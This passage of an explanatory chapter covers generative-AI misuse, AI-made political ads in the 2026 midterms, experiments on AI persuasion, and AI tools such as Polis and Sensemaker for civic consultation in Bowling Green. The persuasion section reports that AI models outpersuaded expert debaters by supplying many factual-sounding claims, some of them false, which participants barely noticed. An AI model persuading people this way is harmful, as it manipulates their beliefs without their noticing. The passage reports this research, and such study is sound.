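The paper presents these percentages as shares of cases, but they are correct only as shares of the 249 times the researchers recorded a tactic, so a case that used two tactics counts twice. The ranking may well be right, but the 27% figure does not mean that 27% of the 191 cases were attempts to influence opinion.

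Some cases broke no law or company policy. Consultants for a Philadelphia sheriff filled her campaign website with invented positive news stories, and an Argentine presidential candidate's staff made images of him as a soldier. Two activist groups recreated the voices of people killed in school shootings to press Congress for gun control. The researchers worry that such uses make it harder to tell a genuine public figure from a manufactured one. They also describe a "liar's dividend", in which powerful people dismiss authentic but damaging recordings as fakes.

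### What the press reports miss

The data probably overrepresent striking cases and public figures, because journalists are more likely to write about an impersonation of a president than about a slightly better phishing email. They also omit operations that nobody detected and attacks that companies kept private. The finding that most misuse was simple therefore partly reflects what reporters could see. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge both the skew and the gaps, and suggest a system for sharing anonymised incidents, similar to one in aviation.

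Counting incidents also does not measure harm, since a $25 million fraud and a crude fake photograph each count as one case. The study does not compare the misuse of generative AI with older methods of manipulation. In a summary for DeepMind, *Mapping the misuse of generative AI* (2024), Marchal and Xu write that anecdotal evidence suggests traditional manipulation was still more common. The study is good evidence of the forms that misuse took, but it cannot show whether generative AI increased the total amount of deception.

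404 Media, a technology news site, noted that the warning came from one of the biggest companies building and promoting generative AI. The paper's definition of misuse favours developers in one respect, because it covers deliberate acts by users and leaves out harm from a model's own errors, such as invented facts or biased answers. But the researchers also point out that many abuses depend on qualities developers are working to improve, such as photorealism, and that restricting some capabilities may be justified.

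Marchal and Xu report that Google uses the research to develop safeguards. They mention two disclosure rules, one for realistic synthetic videos on YouTube and one for altered or generated material in election advertisements, but do not show that the paper led to either.

### Misuse and persuasion by late 2026

Cyberattacks made up 3 of the 249 tactics recorded in the 2024 data, or about 1%. Secrecy probably made that figure too low even then, and it is no guide to the danger now because the models have also changed. In early 2024 they could help a hacker write code, but by late 2026 they could complete long technical tasks on their own.

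Political use of AI has grown openly. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports that by 4 September researchers had found at least 164 American political advertisements made or enhanced with AI, backed by just under $80 million, up from 33 advertisements and about $20 million in May. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reports that the $187 million was more than 3,000 times the amount for the 2024 elections. The multiple is so large partly because the 2024 amount it implies is only about $62,000.

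An advertisement "enhanced" with AI may contain nothing false, so these totals don't measure deception. The Wesleyan researchers, who found some of the advertisements through news reports and disclaimers, also describe their count as too low. In their September data, 69% of the advertisements carried no AI disclaimer, and Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reported a figure above 70% in October. No federal rule required a disclaimer. Labelling was among the remedies in the assistants paper, but most campaigns didn't adopt it voluntarily.

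The advertisements may not have achieved much. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that they failed to sway voters in the midterms. James Talarico, one of the candidates most targeted by deepfakes, won the Senate race in Texas. Republicans and their allies, who had paid for most of the AI advertising, suffered heavy losses. But these results don't show whether the advertisements worked, because nobody knows how the same candidates would have done without them.

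Experiments give better evidence about conversation, the chapter's main concern. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a person trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the issues and had paid time to prepare. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

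The advantage seems to come from volume. The models wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims in a conversation correlated closely with how far opinions moved. The number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor. Participants could barely tell when a persuader had given them false information.

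That last result supports the concern in the chapter that users will accept an assistant's errors, although these participants had no long relationship with the model and the study did not test their trust in it. The wider claim about propagandists also looks stronger than it did in 2024. *Generative AI Misuse* recorded AI campaign callers as a novelty, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now hold text conversations with the public.

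*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI had sizable effects on political behaviour, including signing real petitions. Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI model raised more money for Save the Children than professional canvassers did when participants could donate part of a £1 bonus.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. The participants were paid volunteers who spent a median of 14 minutes in conversation, which a campaign would struggle to get from ordinary voters. An assistant that people already consult every day would not have that difficulty and could renew the effect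 before it faded. The researchers did not test that arrangement, which is the one Goldberg and her co-authors worried about most.

The results also complicate the case for prebunking, the remedy she knows best. *Generative AI Misuse* recommends extending it to AI-enabled deception, which makes sense for a cloned voice or a fake celebrity investment scheme because people can learn the trick in advance. But a model that persuades by supplying dozens of factual-sounding claims may use none of the techniques that her videos taught viewers to notice.

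## Using AI to improve public conversation

Language models can write persuasive text, and they can also summarise what thousands of people have written. Goldberg's more recent work is about using that second ability to help people discuss shared problems and help officials learn what the public thinks.

For Jigsaw this was a change of direction. Its Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity, helped publishers and platforms find abusive posts. Jigsaw will close it on 31 December 2026, and the Perspective API *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says only that the team is turning to "new challenges" as AI improves. Jigsaw's *Building for Agency in the AI Era* explains the new direction more fully. Many people feel cut off from the decisions that affect their lives. Jigsaw calls this a deficit in "structural agency", a gap between wanting to shape the world and being able to,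 and proposes AI-supported civic conversations as one way to close it. But people gain agency from these conversations only if someone with authority acts on the opinions collected.

### The digital public squares paper

Goldberg made the case for this kind of work in *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues, 2024). The paper grew out of a meeting in New York on 3 April 2024, where its 27 authors and about 50 other experts discussed how AI might change public debate. Goldberg is first author and the other 26 names are in alphabetical order, so she probably led the work, although the paper doesn't record who wrote which part. Her co-authors include political theorists, DeepMind researchers and people who build the tools under discussion. The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments. Goldberg and colleagues (2026) published a revised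 version in the journal *Collective Intelligence* and warned in its abstract that language models "without proper governance" could deepen social divisions.

According to the paper, companies designed the main social media platforms to entertain people and hold their attention. Ranking posts by engagement lets a small number of very active users crowd out everyone else, which makes the public seem more polarised than it is. The authors discuss four technologies that might help: collective dialogue systems, bridging, community moderation and proof of humanity.

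A collective dialogue system is an online tool that lets many people submit statements, vote on each other's, and see where groups agree. On Polis, one of the best known, a statement can have at most 140 characters. Other participants can agree, disagree or pass, but nobody can reply. The software records the votes in a grid, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, and then groups people who vote alike.

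A large conversation produces thousands of short texts and a mass of votes, which can take dozens of hours of skilled work to interpret. A language model could translate the statements, sort them by topic and write a summary for officials and participants. Goldberg and colleagues warn that it may also make things up or misrepresent minority groups. They suggest that an independent body hear complaints about summaries, and that the public be able to see every statement, including those that moderators removed.

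Models could also predict votes. Participants can't read thousands of statements, so most never vote on most of them, and the most active groups can skew the totals. A model can estimate how someone would have voted from the votes they did cast and the wording of the statements. This could make the results more representative, but it also attributes views to people that they never expressed. The authors say that simulated participation could weaken the public's control over the process and give a convincing but false picture of opinion, so organisers must at least disclose it.

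### Ranking by agreement across groups

Bridging means ranking or promoting content by how much approval it gets across groups that usually disagree. Meta began using a version of it for Facebook comments in 2021, favouring those that very different users liked. According to Goldberg and colleagues, views of bullying comments fell in Meta's internal tests, while total comment views rose by 0.69%. This suggests that a platform can use bridging without losing activity, though the evidence comes from Meta itself.

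The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit that maintains Polis, explains the tool's simple bridging score in *Group Informed Consensus*. The score is Polis's, not Goldberg's. For each opinion group, Polis divides the number of agree votes plus 1 by the number of all votes plus 2. It then multiplies the results for all the groups. The extra 1 and 2 set a group's estimate at one half when nobody in it has voted, and stop a few early votes from counting too heavily.

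Suppose a conversation has one group of 300 people and another of 100, and everyone votes on two statements.

| Statement | Agree in group of 300 | Agree in group of 100 | Overall support | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 270 | 20 | 72.5% | 0.18 |
| B | 180 | 60 | 60% | 0.36 |

Statement A scores 271/302 × 21/102, or about 0.18, and statement B scores 181/302 × 61/102, or about 0.36. A has more supporters, but B scores twice as high because most people in both groups accept it.

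The score protects the smaller group from being outvoted, but also gives that group a near-veto. The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that the score depends heavily on how the software divides people into groups. If the same 400 people counted as a single group, A would win by 0.72 to 0.60.

This calculation needs no language model, but a platform can use one to judge the text itself, without tracking who liked it. The model scores each comment for qualities such as curiosity, compassion or reasoned argument, and the platform ranks the comments by score. Jigsaw added experimental scores of this kind to Perspective, the service it is now closing. Goldberg and colleagues worry that such ranking could reward bland, inoffensive remarks, and that users could game it, for example with sarcastic questions that pass for curiosity. It could also push down protest and dissent, which a democracy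 needs.

### Moderators and proof of humanity

Volunteers moderate many communities on Reddit, Discord and Facebook, and the abuse they receive and the volume of posts wear them out. A language model could use a community's posts, rules, reports and appeals to draft new rules, flag posts that break the rules and sort appeals by urgency. Moderators would have a shorter queue and still make the difficult decisions.

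The main risk is that a model will favour styles of language that are common in its training data and treat other groups unfairly. It may also misapply a community's rules. The paper cites a study in which ChatGPT 3.5 did worse than chance at moderating Reddit communities that required expertise. That model is long out of date, but even a much better one needs information about what each community considers acceptable. Goldberg and colleagues also want platforms to pay moderators or give them more support.

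Proof-of-humanity systems try to establish that a person is behind an account. This has become more urgent because language models can write convincing fake personas, and AI can now solve the picture puzzles that websites long used to keep bots out. A system might check a passport, an iris scan or a digital credential from a trusted institution to confirm that the user is human. A technique called a zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they hold a valid credential without revealing who they are.

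These systems could exclude people or expose them to surveillance. Some people have no iris to scan, for instance, and a government could later use the records for another purpose. Verification also doesn't stop a real person from spreading propaganda or letting a bot post from a verified account.

### The Bowling Green consultation

Jigsaw ran a large trial of a collective dialogue system in Bowling Green, Kentucky. The city is in Warren County, which had about 150,000 residents at the end of 2025 and is projected to have 233,000 by 2050, according to the BG 2050 initiative's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026). County leaders wanted residents' views on how to manage the growth. Doug Gorman, the county's chief elected official, told PBS that an ordinary town hall meeting drew about 23 people, 20 of them unhappy.

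The consultation, "What Could BG Be?", ran on Polis from 14 February to 17 March 2025. *We Asked. You answered*, Polygraph's public report on the results, lists 7,890 participants and 1,034,868 votes. Participants voted on 3,940 ideas, according to Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas*. Moderators had removed many others, mainly because they repeated existing ones. Horowitz (2025) reported in *BG 2050* that, with more than a week to go, moderators had cut about 5,500 statements to nearly 3,500.

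The average participant voted on about 131 ideas, only about 3% of the total, but each idea still received about 260 votes on average, enough for a reasonable estimate of what participants thought of it. PBS put turnout at about 10% of Bowling Green's residents, but the consultation was open to the whole county, and the 7,890 participants were only about 5% of its population. They volunteered, and the organisers stored no demographic data, so nobody can check whether they resembled the rest of the county or which groups were missing.

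The organisers tried to reach beyond the usual volunteers. Jigsaw's *How to use Google AI to Understand Large-Scale Conversation* describes outreach in churches and mosques and publicity in several languages. The resulting group was probably much broader than a meeting of 23 people, but it was still made up of volunteers and so was not a representative sample.

Jigsaw's main contribution was Sensemaker, a tool that turns thousands of comments and votes into a summary that participants and decision-makers can use. Sensemaker prompts Gemini, Google's language model, to identify topics and subtopics and sort the comments into them. Gemini then summarises each subtopic using only the comments in it, and combines these summaries into an overview. Sensemaker uses the vote counts to find areas of agreement and disagreement. In Bowling Green, it produced 12 topics and 70 subtopics.

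A summary can leave out what some people said, though even a poor one can't change the agreement figures, which come from votes. The report's overview of equity and inclusion mentions racial equity (21 ideas), accessibility (18) and economic empowerment (18), but not LGBTQ+ support, which also had 21 ideas. That subject appears in the list of subtopics, but someone who read only the overview would miss it. The report includes an instruction to verify its conclusions before using them to make decisions.

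One omission doesn't establish a pattern, but *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found one in other systems. The researchers tested 18 language models on 3,000 opinions from Americans, and the models' summaries tended to under-represent minority positions. The researchers scored the summaries with a model trained on human ratings, whose scores correlated only moderately with people's (about 0.48). They didn't test Sensemaker, which may leave out less because it summarises one subtopic at a time.

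Jigsaw reports that 90% of the local leaders it surveyed understood the community's wishes better afterwards. The leaders estimated that the report had saved them an average of 28 days of reading. Jigsaw's guide doesn't give the number of leaders surveyed, and nobody analysed the same comments by hand to check either the time saved or the accuracy.

According to the guide, the local consultancy Innovation Engine organised the project with the county, The Computational Democracy Project provided Polis, and the design studio Polygraph built the public report. The guide names no Jigsaw employee. Goldberg led research and development at Jigsaw at the time, but her part in Sensemaker and the consultation is undocumented.

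### What officials did next

The county had about 100 volunteers working in eight groups on subjects such as housing, public health and tourism. They reviewed the public's ideas alongside their own and wrote recommendations. On 30 April 2026 the BG 2050 initiative presented nine priorities to the Fiscal Court, the county's governing body. The priorities include developing the riverfront, expanding early childhood education and making healthcare easier to reach.

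The riverfront is the clearest link between the votes and the plan. According to the Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?*, Gorman had singled out its redevelopment as an idea with more than 80% positive feedback. For most other priorities, the residents' influence is hard to separate from the volunteers'. The organisers had also chosen the eight subjects before consulting the public. One was "storytelling", and the plan's first priority is to tell the region's story with "oneness".

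A presentation to the Fiscal Court doesn't commit the county to pay for anything. The plan recommends five-year cycles with measurable targets and more public feedback, which would let residents check whether their votes made a difference. So far, the consultation has shown that residents can help shape a list of recommendations, but Jigsaw hopes to give them more agency than that.

### We the People

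Jigsaw's next project, "We the People", was national. In July 2025 the Napolitan Institute, founded by the pollster Scott Rasmussen, announced that it was partnering with Jigsaw on the project to mark the 250th anniversary of American independence. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Jigsaw CEO Yasmin Green on the power of AI in polling* that Jigsaw used an AI chatbot to question real people, rather than polling simulated ones as some companies do, and let them keep talking about whatever was on their minds.

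Rasmussen describes the outcome in *A 21st Century Declaration of American Ideals* (Townhall, 2026). The conversation involved 2,409 people, at least five from each of the 435 congressional districts, and produced more than 1.6 million words about freedom and equality. Participants gave their own views, responded to historic statements and to each other, and then voted on statements for a declaration. A statement needed approval from participants in at least two-thirds of the districts.

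Recruiting people from every district fixed one weakness of Bowling Green's open invitation. But each district had only five or six participants, so one person could easily change its result. The two-thirds rule also differs from bridging as Polis measures it. A minority that made up a fifth of every district would lose in almost all of them, whereas Polis could identify its members as a group and give their opposition great weight.

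The Civic Tech Field Guide's *What Do Freedom & Equality Mean to Americans Today?* reports that the share of participants who felt "heard by other Americans" rose from 40% to 68%, and that 94% felt the conversation represented them. Jigsaw's *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI* reports that nearly 80% said they better understood other people's views. These results are encouraging, but the participants chose to take part, and the figures measure how they felt about the process, not whether the summaries were accurate.

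Agreement on ideals is also easier to find than agreement on policy. People on opposite sides of most legal disputes could accept the statement in Power 107's *AI polling* that the law should apply to everyone in the same way. Rasmussen nevertheless presents the results as confirming the themes of his forthcoming book, which argues that a small elite rejects America's founding ideals. The sponsor's interest in promoting a thesis is a good reason to publish the underlying responses as well as the declaration.

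### What facilitators want from AI

Goldberg also co-wrote *Facilitation in the AI Era* (2025), a study of people who lead group discussions for a living. Ian Beacock and Emily Saltz led the research. In February and March 2025, they interviewed 22 facilitators on six continents, including peace negotiators and organisers of citizens' assemblies. They also showed the facilitators rough ideas for AI tools and observed discussions in the United States, Australia and Canada. Thirteen of the 17 authors are facilitators who had taken part, so the report is a good account of their needs but not an independent test of any tool.

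Most of the facilitators cared more about making new kinds of discussion possible than about saving time. Participants often need to do the slow work of listening, arguing and compromising for themselves, because that is how they come to trust the result. The main exception was a consultation with too many comments to read, where several facilitators thought language models would be extremely useful. Bowling Green was such a case, so the finding supports using Sensemaker there, but not using AI to shorten a citizens' assembly.

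The facilitators were interested in live summaries of discussions, but feared that showing them to participants could steer the outcome. They wanted participants to be able to challenge what the AI wrote. Some also worried that the AI's perfect memory could prolong arguments, because groups often reach agreement by letting old objections go.

The study distinguishes gathering ideas from making a decision together. In it, Goldberg's co-authors warn that a large online consultation can seem like "more talk, no action" if nobody has promised to use the results, and that participants may feel exploited. This is close to the main objection to Jigsaw's civic work.

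### Consensus, power and Google's role

In *Computing consensus* (2026), Janet Connor, an anthropologist at Leiden University, questions whether Polis finds consensus at all. She studied how the developers and the press talk about Polis, and argues that they treat consensus as a pattern already present in people's votes, when people actually create it by talking to each other. In her view, adding language models would produce "illusions of consensus", vague statements that many people accept because they leave out the real conflict. She describes a Dutch civic group that gave up Polis after one trial because its members saw no meaningful connection between the statements Polis had identified as consensus.

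Connor didn't study Sensemaker or the 2025 Bowling Green consultation, and her criticism is weaker where organisers use votes only to learn which ideas are popular. Goldberg and colleagues had already written that deliberation requires people to exchange reasons as well as give opinions. But Jigsaw calls the Bowling Green consultation a "town hall" and a "conversation". Participants couldn't answer each other, so "survey" would be a more modest and accurate word for much of what happened.

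The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* raises a related concern about who sets the agenda. It notes that AI companies fund research on democracy and define democracy in terms of deliberation and choosing citizens by lot, although deliberation is only one aspect of it. Jigsaw is in a similar position because it helps design the consultations, supplies the AI and publishes much of the evidence that they work.

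Jigsaw's best answer is that Sensemaker is open source. Anyone can inspect the code, and developers can replace Gemini with another company's model. This matters because Jigsaw decided to close Perspective, its proprietary tool for measuring toxicity. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes how research fields had come to depend on that one tool as the standard measure. If Jigsaw lost interest in Sensemaker, a county could keep using the code, but it would have to find someone to maintain it and pay for a model to run it.
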